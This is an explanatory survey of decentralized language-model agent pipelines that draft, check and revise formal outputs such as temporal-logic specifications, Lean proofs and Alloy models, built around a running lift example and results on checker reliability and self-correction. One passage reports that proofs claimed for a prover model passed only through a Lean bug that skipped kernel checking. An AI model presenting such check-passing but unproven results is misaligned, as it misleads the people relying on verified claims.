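# Language-model agents that refine formal outputs without a central controller

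## What these pipelines are and what it means to have no controller

A language model is a program that continues text. Engineers turn one into an agent by adding software that lets it read files, run other programs and try again after a failure. Researchers increasingly use groups of agents to work together on a text in a formal language, such as a machine-checkable proof, a specification of how a device must behave, a plan or a computer program. In many groups, one agent acts as the controller, assigning tasks and judging the results. Other groups produce a finished text without a controller, and the agents draft, check and correct it among themselves.

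These groups range in size from two agents to tens of thousands. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) used about 30,000 agents within one week to translate a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### A sentence about a lift

Take the sentence "the lift's doors are never open while it moves". An engineer who wants a computer to test a lift's control program against that sentence must first put it into a formal language. A common choice is linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". `G` means "at every moment from now on", `F` means "at some moment", `X` means "at the next moment", and `U` joins two conditions so that one holds until the other does. With `->` for "if ... then" and `!` for "not", the sentence becomes:

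`G(moving -> !open)`

Suppose three agents share the job. The drafter writes `F(moving -> !open)`. This is wrong because a lift that stands still for a single instant satisfies the formula, even if it travels with its doors open at all other times. The checker translates the formula back into English without looking at the original sentence, then compares the two and reports that the translation has "at some moment" where the engineer wanted "never". The reviser changes `F` to `G`, and the checker passes the new draft.

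The slip is realistic. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), a user asks for a projector's blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes, but the first formula translates back as closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". In that case, a person rather than an agent compares the translation with the request.

Even a sensible formula involves choices. The two-floor lift in *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) uses `f0` and `f1` for the floors and `ser` for open doors, with no `moving`. Its safety rule is `G((f0 & ser) -> X(!f1))`, plus the same rule with the floors swapped. The formula means that if the doors are open at floor 0, the lift is not at floor 1 at the next step. This forbids the lift from leaving a floor with its doors open but allows it to arrive with them already open. Whether the rule matches the engineer's sentence depends on what the engineer meant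 by "moves". Such a match between a formal text and the intention behind it is called faithfulness, and people without training in logic cannot easily judge it. One remedy, in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), is to make the model explain each part of the formula beside the phrase it came from.

### Agents, contexts, tools and checkers

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the usual definition of an agent as a model plus a harness, which is all the software around the model. The model can only produce text. When that text contains a request in a set format (a tool call), the harness runs the tool, which might be a literature search, a file edit or Lean, and adds the result to the model's context. The context is all the input the model has when it produces the next word, including its instructions, earlier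 messages, tool results and its own previous output.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) writes the same loop as three equations. At step *t*, an agent with history *h<sub>t</sub>* uses its decision function π to pick an action, α<sub>t</sub> = π(*h<sub>t</sub>*). The environment returns an observation, *o<sub>t</sub>* = E(α<sub>t</sub>). The pair (α<sub>t</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*) is then added to the history to give *h<sub>t+1</sub>*, which is shortened if it no longer fits in the context. For the lift's drafter, *h<sub>0</sub>* contains the engineer's sentence, α<sub>0</sub> might be a call that sends the draft formula to a parser, and *o<sub>0</sub>* is the parser's output.

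Under this definition, two agents don't have to be different models. The drafter and the checker may well be the same model with different instructions, contexts and tools. The separation can still matter, because a model's recall gets worse as its context fills up, an effect that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls "context rot".

Writers differ on how much freedom a model needs to count as an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves "agent" for a model that directs its own process, and uses "workflow" for models that a program calls along predefined paths. By that definition, the lift's trio is a workflow because its members are called in a set order. Much of the research on proofs and specifications uses the term more loosely and counts each role as an agent, regardless of what starts it. The looser usage is more convenient for comparing these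 systems, since the same drafter can run under a script at one time and pick its own tasks at another.

A formal output is a text in a language with exact rules, so that a machine can check at least part of it. A checker is whatever accepts or rejects a draft. The main pairings are these:

- A proof in Lean goes to the kernel, a small program that accepts it only if every step follows. Acceptance leaves open whether the theorem is the one the source meant, so the textbook project in *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) adds a separate review for that.
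- A specification like the lift formula goes to a parser, which tests its grammar, and then to a verification tool; *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) names NuSMV and Spot. A model checker such as NuSMV also needs a description of the lift, and tests whether every possible run of that lift obeys the formula.
- A plan, often in the planning language PDDL, goes to a plan validator. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), one agent has the job of reading the validator's output and fixing the syntax.
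- A program goes to a compiler and a test suite.

A checker can also be another language model, but this is a much weaker check. *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of checker in its list of earlier systems. It says that Danus and Ansatz, which build collections of mathematical facts, admit a fact after a language model reviews it, without a proof kernel. Either kind of checker can accept a wrong draft, which is called a false acceptance. For example, the parser would accept `F(moving -> !open)` because the formula is grammatical.

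### Four places where control can sit

Any group of agents has to settle which agent works on what, whose version counts, and when to stop. A controller agent, a fixed script, the rules of a shared store, or a human can control these decisions.

A controller, which many papers call an orchestrator, is an agent that assigns work to the others, collects their results and decides when to stop. It may not have the power to judge whether those results are correct. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), the controller follows a human supervisor's instructions, plans the Lean project, splits it into bounded tasks and sends them to specialists. The controller in Danus, as Liu describes it, plans routes and assigns small problems to between three and nine workers. It does no mathematics, and its tool permissions stop it from adding to the group's accepted facts.

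A fixed script is an ordinary program that calls the agents in a preset order. The lift needs only a short script that calls the drafter and then the checker. If the checker has complaints, the script calls the reviser and checks again, giving up after ten rounds. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes the same three roles in Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, which has a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Scripts can also do some of the repair. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which turns sentences into temporal logic, a program tries small edits on a draft that does not parse, such as adding a missing parenthesis. After a set number of failures, it passes the draft to a neural network trained on broken and corrected examples.

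Rethlas, another system in Liu's notes, is harder to classify. It writes its proofs in English, so its output is not strictly formal, but it uses the standard loop, in which a generation agent writes a proof and a verification agent checks it. The two repeat this until the verification agent finds no critical errors or gaps. Some of the control is purely mechanical, such as a rule that blocks literature search in odd-numbered rounds and allows it in even ones. However, the generation agent chooses its own next move and can start subagents to pursue competing plans. When it does, it acts as a small controller of those subagents, but it does not control the verification agent.

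Agents can also coordinate through a shared record that all of them can read and add to, if it has rules. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler with no orchestrating agent. Each agent picked its next problem and claimed it by writing a small file into a shared code repository, and the version-control program git kept two agents from claiming the same one. In the textbook project of Gloeckle and colleagues, an agent's work enters the main text only if it merges without conflict, the whole repository still builds, and a mathematical and an engineering reviewer both approve. For the lift, the shared record would be a folder of formulas in which any idle agent may take one marked "unchecked".

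Finally, a human can steer while the agents work. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, the user reads each back-translation and accepts it or objects, for up to ten rounds. Even with this feedback, one longer request, with a pickup, a delivery deadline and a speed limit, was still wrong in round ten, and the system returned it as unresolved.

Real projects mix these and move between them. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean system that changed twice in about six months. It began as a single agent with tools, became a fixed sequence of writers, reviewers and provers with a person making the final check, and ended up with a controller that dispatches specialists and further controllers below it. The team attributes these changes to better models, which could take over more of the work. That is plausible, but the team measured the effects of almost none of the design changes,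 so the history is good evidence of what builders chose but only weak evidence that each choice was an improvement.

"No controller" means only that no language-model agent directs the others. The script, the store's rules and the human may all remain, and most systems called decentralized have at least one of them. Carlini's agents had a looping program to restart them, git to settle their claims, and a human who put most of his effort into the tests they used to judge their progress. EinsteinArena, which *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) includes in a short survey, is more loosely organized. Different users supply its agents, which interact asynchronously through shared submissions and discussions, but it still has verifiers.

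### Who may send messages to whom

Comparative research usually sorts systems by their channels of communication. Kim and colleagues define five arrangements this way, and the lift can illustrate each.

| Arrangement | Who may send messages to whom | The lift sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Single | There is only one agent | One agent drafts the formula, rereads it and corrects it |
| Independent | Each agent to a final collecting step, never to another agent | Three agents each write a formula, and the collecting step joins the three answers without comparing them |
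| Centralized | The controller and each worker to one another; workers never to other workers | A controller asks one worker for a draft and another for a check, then decides whether to stop |
| Decentralized | Every agent to every other agent | Three agents propose formulas, read one another's and debate in rounds until they agree |
| Hybrid | As in centralized, plus some messages between workers | The controller assigns the work, and the drafter and checker also exchange notes |

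An agent that criticizes its own draft still counts as a single agent, since all the reasoning happens in one loop. If each agent takes up to *k* steps, a single agent makes on the order of *k* model calls, while *n* agents debating for *d* rounds make on the order of *d* × *n* × *k*. All-to-all messaging among *n* agents also requires *n*(*n* − 1) one-way channels, which comes to six for the lift's three agents and 240 for a 16-agent team like Carlini's. A controller with 16 workers would need 32.

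Many of the systems above fit none of the five. The draft-check-revise loop passes messages along a fixed path, with no debate and no controller. Carlini's agents sent each other no messages and interacted only through the repository. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme covers communication channels and leaves out other design choices, such as how memory works. They also set aside the older "blackboard" systems, in which programs cooperate through a common store, because those assume structured messages instead of natural language. Their measurements for "decentralized" groups are therefore measurements of scheduled debate, and applying them to agents that share a repository requires a further argument.

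"Decentralized" also has a nearly opposite meaning. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls agents decentralized when each acts on its own local history with no explicit communication, and centralized when they either pool their histories into a shared context or obey a manager. That definition makes a debate among equals centralized, whereas Kim's team calls it decentralized. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking what the agents could read.

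### What builders hope to gain

One hope is that a separate checker will catch errors the drafter misses. According to Liu, models tend to accept their own proofs, as human authors do, and asking a model to check itself reduces errors only slightly. Rethlas's referee therefore sees only the written proof and its references, not the reasoning behind the proof. Liu lists three problems on which Rethlas did better than the model alone, but the baseline was the model's web interface at its strongest setting, and the extra computation in the loop could explain some of the gain. A drafter and a checker built on the same model may also miss the same errors, a failure that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call monoculture collapse in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

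Specialization is another reason to use several agents. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* says that a sequence of agents "can improve accuracy by letting each agent focus on one thing", and Carlini gave separate agents the jobs of removing duplicate code, improving the compiler's speed and writing documentation. But Kim and colleagues point to a "coordination tax". A single agent has its whole history available, while agents in a group must condense their findings into messages, which loses some of the information.

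The most obvious attraction for a 500-page textbook is that agents can work in parallel. This barely helps with a single lift formula, because the reviser has to wait for the checker.

None of these three benefits depends on leaving out the controller. Danus has a controller as well as a fresh verifier, separate roles and parallel workers. Evidence that groups beat single agents is therefore not evidence for decentralized groups in particular. The first claim can be tested by comparing a group with a single agent that is allowed the same total computation, and the second by comparing a group without a controller with a similar group that has one.

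The benefit specific to decentralized groups is that they have no controller to act as a single bottleneck. Reid and colleagues warn that when a controller splits a task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the mistake affects every agent below it, and those agents generally cannot see enough of the whole task to notice. Removing the controller removes that weak point, though a shared store can introduce another. In the textbook project of Gloeckle and colleagues, all finished work passed through one merge queue, which became a bottleneck. Some pull requests waited so long that they no longer fitted the current text, and the agents had to fix them and put them back in the queue.

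## Drafting, checking and revising one output

The lift's drafter, checker and reviser followed a loop that many systems share. For a source text *T* and a limit of *K* checks, it runs like this:

1. The drafter reads *T* and writes a draft, *D*.
2. The checker examines *D* and either accepts it or returns an objection.
3. If the checker accepted *D*, the loop stops and outputs it.
4. If *K* checks have passed without an acceptance, the loop stops and reports a failure.
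5. Otherwise the reviser writes a new *D* that answers the objection, and the loop returns to step 2.

The loop's builder has to choose what goes into each agent's or tool's context. The drafter gets *T* and the rules of the formal language. A checking agent gets *D* and usually *T*, but often, as with Rethlas's referee, not the drafter's reasoning. A model checker gets only *D* and a list of formal properties, since it can't process English. The reviser gets *T*, *D* and the objection, plus its own failed attempts if it keeps its message history.

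Extra text in a language model's context can make its revisions worse. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) asked a model to revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, and the model broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when Reitich added a helper text written by another model to the context and changed nothing else.

### How far to trust an accepted draft

The simplest case to calculate is a reviser that ignores the objection and starts again, so that every draft is fresh and independent of the ones before. Let each draft be right with probability *p*. The checker accepts a wrong draft with probability *a* (a false acceptance) and rejects a right one with probability *b*. One round can then end in four ways:

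- a right draft passes, with probability *p*(1 − *b*);
- a right draft fails, with probability *pb*;
- a wrong draft passes, with probability (1 − *p*)*a*;
- a wrong draft fails, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

Only a pass produces an output. The chance that an accepted draft is right is therefore the share of passes that come from right drafts:

*R* = *p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

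The number of rounds does not appear in *R*. Each new round repeats the same gamble, and whichever round ends the loop, the accepted draft has the same chance of being right. More rounds only raise the chance of getting an output at all. If *A* is the bottom line of the fraction, which is the chance of a pass in one round, the chance of an output within *K* rounds is 1 − (1 − *A*)<sup>*K*</sup>. With *p* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1, three different checkers give these results:

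| False acceptance rate *a* | Output after one round | Output within three rounds | Accepted output is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 54.8% | 90.8% | 98.5% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 96.1% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 99.4% | 66% |

The worst checker in the table is also the one most likely to deliver something, so a high completion rate says little about quality.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same ceiling applies to a program that draws many candidates and submits a random one of those that pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already argued that no budget can lift accuracy above the ceiling for code checked by unit tests. It names proof checkers as an exception. A proof kernel's *a* is practically zero, so *R* is practically 1 for the theorem as stated.

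The formula describes one task. Over a batch of tasks of mixed difficulty, extra rounds can lower the share of accepted outputs that are right. Suppose half the tasks are easy (*p* = 0.9) and half are hard (*p* = 0.1), with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. After one round, 75% of the accepted outputs are right. If the loop continues until every task has an accepted output, only 61% are, because the outputs accepted in later rounds are mostly wrong answers to hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. When they applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if they assigned no penalty to computation.

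The rate *a* depends on the drafter as well as the checker. Iyengar measured how often wrong HumanEval programs passed the benchmark's original tests. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right. GPT-4o's accepted programs can still be more reliable, since its *p* is much higher, and Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing programs failed a more thorough test suite more often. But a builder who upgrades the drafter needs a new estimate of *a*.

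Wrongly rejecting a good output usually just adds rounds of revision, but if the agent has only one attempt, the output is lost. In Iyengar's data on software-repair agents, filtering a single attempt with a language-model checker cut the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected good patches and the agent had no second try.

### Revision with no acceptance test

Most revisers read the objection to a draft and edit that draft, so successive drafts are not independent. Some loops have no acceptance test. They run a set number of rounds and output the result of the last one.

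Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the chance that the draft is right after *t* rounds. Suppose each round repairs a wrong draft with probability *f* and spoils a right one with probability *s*. Then:

*x<sub>t+1</sub>* = (1 − *s*)*x<sub>t</sub>* + *f*(1 − *x<sub>t</sub>*)

The chance *x* that the output is correct stops changing when repairs balance damage, *f*(1 − *x*) = *sx*, which gives *x* = *f*/(*f* + *s*). Each round multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − *f* − *s*. With *f* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, the balance point is 75%, so revision helps a drafter whose chance starts below 75% and harms one whose chance starts above it. A starting chance of 85% falls to 81%, 78.6% and 77.2% over three rounds, while one of 50% rises to 60% and then 66% over two.

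Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive this curve in other notation. They estimated the two rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict five rounds, for eight models and eight benchmarks. The predictions closely matched the measured curves. They revised answers by asking older models the question again, without outside feedback, so the fit is weaker evidence about a reviser that receives a detailed objection.

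Reitich uses the same arithmetic to derive a break-even rule, under which revision raises accuracy only if *f* exceeds *s* multiplied by *x*/(1 − *x*). That multiplier is 3 when 75% of drafts are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a reviser that spoils more than one in 19 right drafts lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

In Reitich's own experiment, two models solved 500 arithmetic problems, each with access to the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 alone got 83.8% right. With Mistral's solutions in its context, it corrected 32 wrong answers but got 114 wrong that it had previously got right, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% with Llama's solutions, as it corrected 263 answers and made ten right ones wrong. When agents in a group read one another's drafts, accuracy may rise or fall depending on whose answer the group keeps.

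An acceptance test ends the loop once a draft passes, so the reviser can't change that draft. With a perfect test, *s* is zero and accuracy climbs towards 100% as long as *f* stays above zero. If an imperfect test accepts a wrong draft, the loop also ends and the error remains.

### Blind spots that drafter and checker share

So far *a* has been a fixed number, as if the checker were equally likely to accept any wrong draft. That is probably not true when the same model drafts and checks. Suppose the lift's drafter takes "while it moves" to exclude the moment of arrival, and writes a formula that lets the lift arrive with its doors open. A checker built on the same model is likely to read the phrase the same way and accept the formula. The checker then tends to miss the mistakes the drafter makes, so *a* is higher than it would be in a test on randomly chosen errors.

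The size of the effect depends on how strongly the errors correlate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that each judge the same false claim. If they wrongly accept it with probabilities *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept it with probability

*e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(*e*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>)) √(*e*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>)).

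If two models wrongly accept false claims 10% and 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will accept a given false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.26 between their errors raises that to 2.2%, and a correlation of 0.36 raises it to 2.9%. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity.

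Pairing models from different families is the standard remedy, but it helped very little in these measurements. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another kind of classifier, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual error rates also matter, so a checker that is more independent but less accurate may not help. The study covered 15 open-weight models judging fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, so their figures could understate the problem for a drafter and its checker.

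Larger surveys have found similar results. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. Using one model's answers to grade others inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader, because their shared mistakes were marked correct.

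*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

A panel of checkers has the same problem. When the formula for *R* is written as odds, a checker multiplies the odds that a draft is right by (1 − *b*)/*a*, so more checkers help only if they raise that ratio. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A single judge, picked at random, accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.84. A majority of nine such calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, a ratio of 1.79. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, and majority votes tended to accept those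 too. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls raised the ratio by about 40%.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial test for shared errors that needs no reference answers. It gives both models a claim and its opposite in separate questions. For the lift, the claims could be "this formula lets the doors be open during travel" and "this formula never lets the doors be open during travel". If both models accept both claims, both have made an error. In the models' text answers, this caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors. The test misses errors where both models consistently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, as they would if they misread the engineer's sentence in the same way.

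### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

The extreme case of a shared blind spot is a model that reviews its own answer with no outside help. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested this. According to the figures Reitich cites, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 grade-school word problems, but only 183 of its answers were right after it reviewed them. When the experimenters let it revise only the nine answers they knew to be wrong, it corrected four, for a total of 195. Since the unaided review could have corrected at most nine answers, Reitich calculates that it changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

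In 2024, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found a similar contrast on number puzzles, graph colouring and planning. GPT-4's answers got worse when it criticised them itself and improved when a sound external checker assessed them. On that basis, Kambhampati's group proposed LLM-Modulo, a general design in which a language model suggests plans and outside critics test them and send back objections.

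Later work has made the verdict on unaided review less uniform. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran five models on several kinds of task. They report repairs and damage as shares of all questions. Dividing those by the number of answers that were wrong or right at the start gives *f* and *s*:

| Model and task | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers repaired (*f*) | Right answers spoiled (*s*) |
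|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles (SAT) | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard reasoning, open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

Review did well on the SAT puzzles, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. Finding these values is hard, but checking a proposed answer only requires going through the conditions one by one. On multiple-choice reasoning, Haiku spoiled more than a third of its right answers, but its score hardly changed because it started almost exactly at its balance point, *f*/(*f* + *s*), of about 34%. A nearly constant score may therefore hide many changes to individual answers.

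Stav and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between how checkable a type of problem was and how much review helped. The number is rough because language models rated the checkability, but it is plausible that review helps more when answers are easier to check. *MatSciBench* (2025) supports this with results from materials science, where checking a solution takes nearly as much knowledge as finding it. It tested five models without extended reasoning, and review worsened 342 answers and improved 233. Review did the most damage on easy questions, where more of the first answers were right.

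How hard a formal output is to check depends on the property being checked. A model can check a formula's brackets without much trouble, but deciding whether the formula means what the engineer intended is nearly as hard as writing it.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, already do part of the reviewing in the first draft. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares their traces with those of ordinary models. Both kinds corrected visible errors, such as a contradiction, but the reasoning models also rechecked steps where nothing had visibly gone wrong, which the ordinary models rarely did. A second pass therefore has fewer errors to find and more correct answers to spoil. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) warns that when a model is usually right, even a low rate of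 spoiling correct answers can cancel out a much higher rate of fixing wrong ones.

Telling such a model that it is wrong doesn't always help much either. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models by telling them whether each first answer was right, without giving the solution. Compared with plain self-review, this added 7.4 points for GPT-4o but only 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Revisions after the first added almost nothing, whether the model revised its own work or another model joined in.

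*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models may correct fewer of their errors because more of those errors lie in how they set up the problem. Of GPT-3.5's errors, 62% were calculation slips, which a model can catch by rechecking its work. Only 22% of the stronger DeepSeek's errors were of this kind, and most of the others were in its setup of the problem. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors and DeepSeek corrected 20%. The pattern comes from only three models, all since overtaken. If it holds more widely, a strong model needs an objection that shows where its draft goes wrong, since a bare rejection will help it little.

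### SpecMAS: repair from a counterexample

A model checker can supply that kind of objection. When a property fails, it returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run of the system that breaks the property. Agrawal, Ranade and colleagues (2025), in *SpecMAS*, built their loop around this. It starts from a standard operating procedure, a plain-language document that describes how a system should work, and proceeds in five steps:

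1. The system reads the procedure and picks out the operating modes, the variables, the transitions between states and the properties that should hold.
2. It writes a model of the described system in the input language of NuSMV.
3. A reasoning agent extracts further properties, including some that the text only implies.
4. NuSMV tests every property against the model.
5. If a property fails, a debugging agent studies the counterexample and corrects the model, and NuSMV tests it again, until all the properties hold.

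For a lift, the property might be `G(moving -> !open)`. If the draft model lets the motor start at any time, NuSMV could return a two-state run in which the lift stands with its doors open and then moves with them open. The run lets the debugging agent see which transition is at fault, and the agent adds the condition that the motor starts only when the doors are closed. If the agent were told only that its specification was wrong, it would have to search the whole model.

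Agrawal and colleagues demonstrate SpecMAS on a set of case studies and say that the closed loop guarantees correctness by construction. The guarantee is that the model satisfies the properties. SpecMAS derives both from the same text, so a misreading can enter both, and NuSMV will then report no violation. A wrong repair can also satisfy a property. For example, a model in which the lift never moves satisfies `G(moving -> !open)`.

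Other systems use the same kind of loop. *PAT-Agent* (2025) has one language model plan the formal model and another write it, and returns counterexamples from a different model checker. TraceFix applies the idea to protocols, the rules by which several agents share locks and exchange messages. Rutgers University reports that on 48 tasks, 62.5% of the protocols passed the model checker at the first attempt, and all passed after repair. The university's Sensing & Reasoning Lab says typical repairs removed circular waits for locks and stopped agents from leaving before the work was done. Passing the model checker did not guarantee a finished task, since agents running the verified protocols completed an average of 89.4% of the work.

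### Repairing Alloy specifications with two agents

It is easier to measure how much a detailed objection helps in an experiment that varies only the feedback. Alhanahnah, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical evaluation of pre-trained large language models*, ran such an experiment on Alloy, a specification language built on relations between sets. Alloy's analyzer searches for cases that break a specification's assertions. One faulty specification in their collection sets out who may grade university assignments. It lets instructors and teaching assistants grade, but does not exclude a teaching assistant who is also a student on the course and could therefore grade their own work.

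A repair agent receives the faulty specification, with no hint of where the fault lies, and proposes a new version. The surrounding program returns the proposal if it is identical to the original. Otherwise it runs the analyzer, and if the analyzer confirms the repair, the loop stops. The agent's instructions also demand that the new version allow at least one valid case, which rules out the Alloy equivalent of a lift that never moves. If the repair fails, the agent gets one of three kinds of feedback and tries again, for up to six rounds:

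- a bare verdict that the proposal did not fix the bug;
- the analyzer's report, in a standard template;
- advice of at most two sentences from a second agent, the instructor, which reads the report and the proposed specification but not the repair agent's history.

The instructor only advises, so the pair has no controller. These are the numbers of specifications repaired, out of 38:

| Language model | Verdict only | Analyzer's report | Instructor's advice |
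|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4-32k | 15 | 16 | 22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17 | 19 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 27 | 28 |

All three columns use the same acceptance test, so the differences come from the content of the objection. Compared with the raw report, the instructor tripled the number of specifications GPT-3.5 repaired but added only one for GPT-4o. Apparently the weaker models needed another agent to interpret the analyzer's report, while the strongest could mostly interpret it alone. The grading policy was one of the exceptions, as only GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o with the instructor repaired it.

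For GPT-4o, the larger test by Alhanahnah and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that two agents beat one. On 357 faulty specifications written by students, the model repaired 176 with the verdict alone, 206 with the report and 201 with the instructor. The team attributes the instructor's shortfall to chance because, when it reran five specifications that only the single agent had repaired, the pair repaired two. But rerunning one side's failures can only improve that side's score. The fair reading is a tie, although the pair used extra model calls.

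The outside feedback helped. In the larger test, GPT-4o made 30 more repairs with the report than with the verdict alone. That put it ahead of the best conventional repair tool, which fixed 185 of the same specifications.

Most successful repairs came early, after a median of one round in most settings. With GPT-4 Turbo and the instructor, ten of the 38 specifications were still broken after six rounds and had hardly changed since the third or fourth. Independent drafts would not stall like that, since each would have the same chance of success. The reviser seems to have got stuck near its earlier attempts. No setting discarded the failed draft and started again from the original, so the experiment did not test whether a restart would have repaired any of the ten.

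## What a formal checker proves and what it misses

A checker compares a draft with a reference, such as a grammar, a list of tests, a formula or a set of axioms. If the checker accepts the draft, the draft is guaranteed to agree with that reference. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how many cases the comparison covers and whether the tests, formula or theorem express what the user meant.

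### Five kinds of checker and their guarantees

The checkers below run from the weakest guarantee to the strongest.

| Checker | What acceptance establishes | For the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text follows the grammar of its language | The wrong formula `F(moving -> !open)` passes |
| Type checker | Every name has a definition, and every operation gets the kind of input it needs | A formula that adds a door to a floor number fails; one that names the wrong floor passes |
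| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the inputs in the suite | The doors stay shut on the ten trips that the tests simulate |
| Model checker | Every run of a model satisfies a formula | The modelled lift never travels with its doors open |
| Proof kernel | A theorem follows from the axioms and definitions | A control rule keeps the doors shut in buildings of any height |

*From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (2025) explains that a model checker usually covers every run by building two automata, simple machines that accept or reject sequences of events. One accepts the runs of the model, and the other accepts sequences that break the property. For `G(moving -> !open)`, those are the sequences that satisfy `F(moving & open)`. A sequence that both automata accept is a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds in every run, even if there are infinitely many,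 a guarantee that no test suite can give. The result applies only to the model, so an engineer has to check separately whether the real lift behaves like it.

A kernel's guarantee depends on the axioms it starts from. Lean's foundations are a little stronger than standard set theory. Logicians already knew that Lean is free of contradictions if and only if the same is true of set theory extended with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are very large sets. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove that Lean and this extended set theory also agree on every formula of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

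Bugs in the software are a more practical worry than the axioms. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a search command report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, relied on this bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a soundness bug in Lean.

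One defence is to check a proof with several kernels. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof. The proof's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

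### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

None of these checks compares the formal statement with the textbook or the engineer's sentence. A valid proof can therefore establish a different theorem from the one intended, a problem called the faithfulness gap.

Sometimes anyone who reads the paper's theorem and the formal statement can see that they differ. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, so a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked it would be mistaken.

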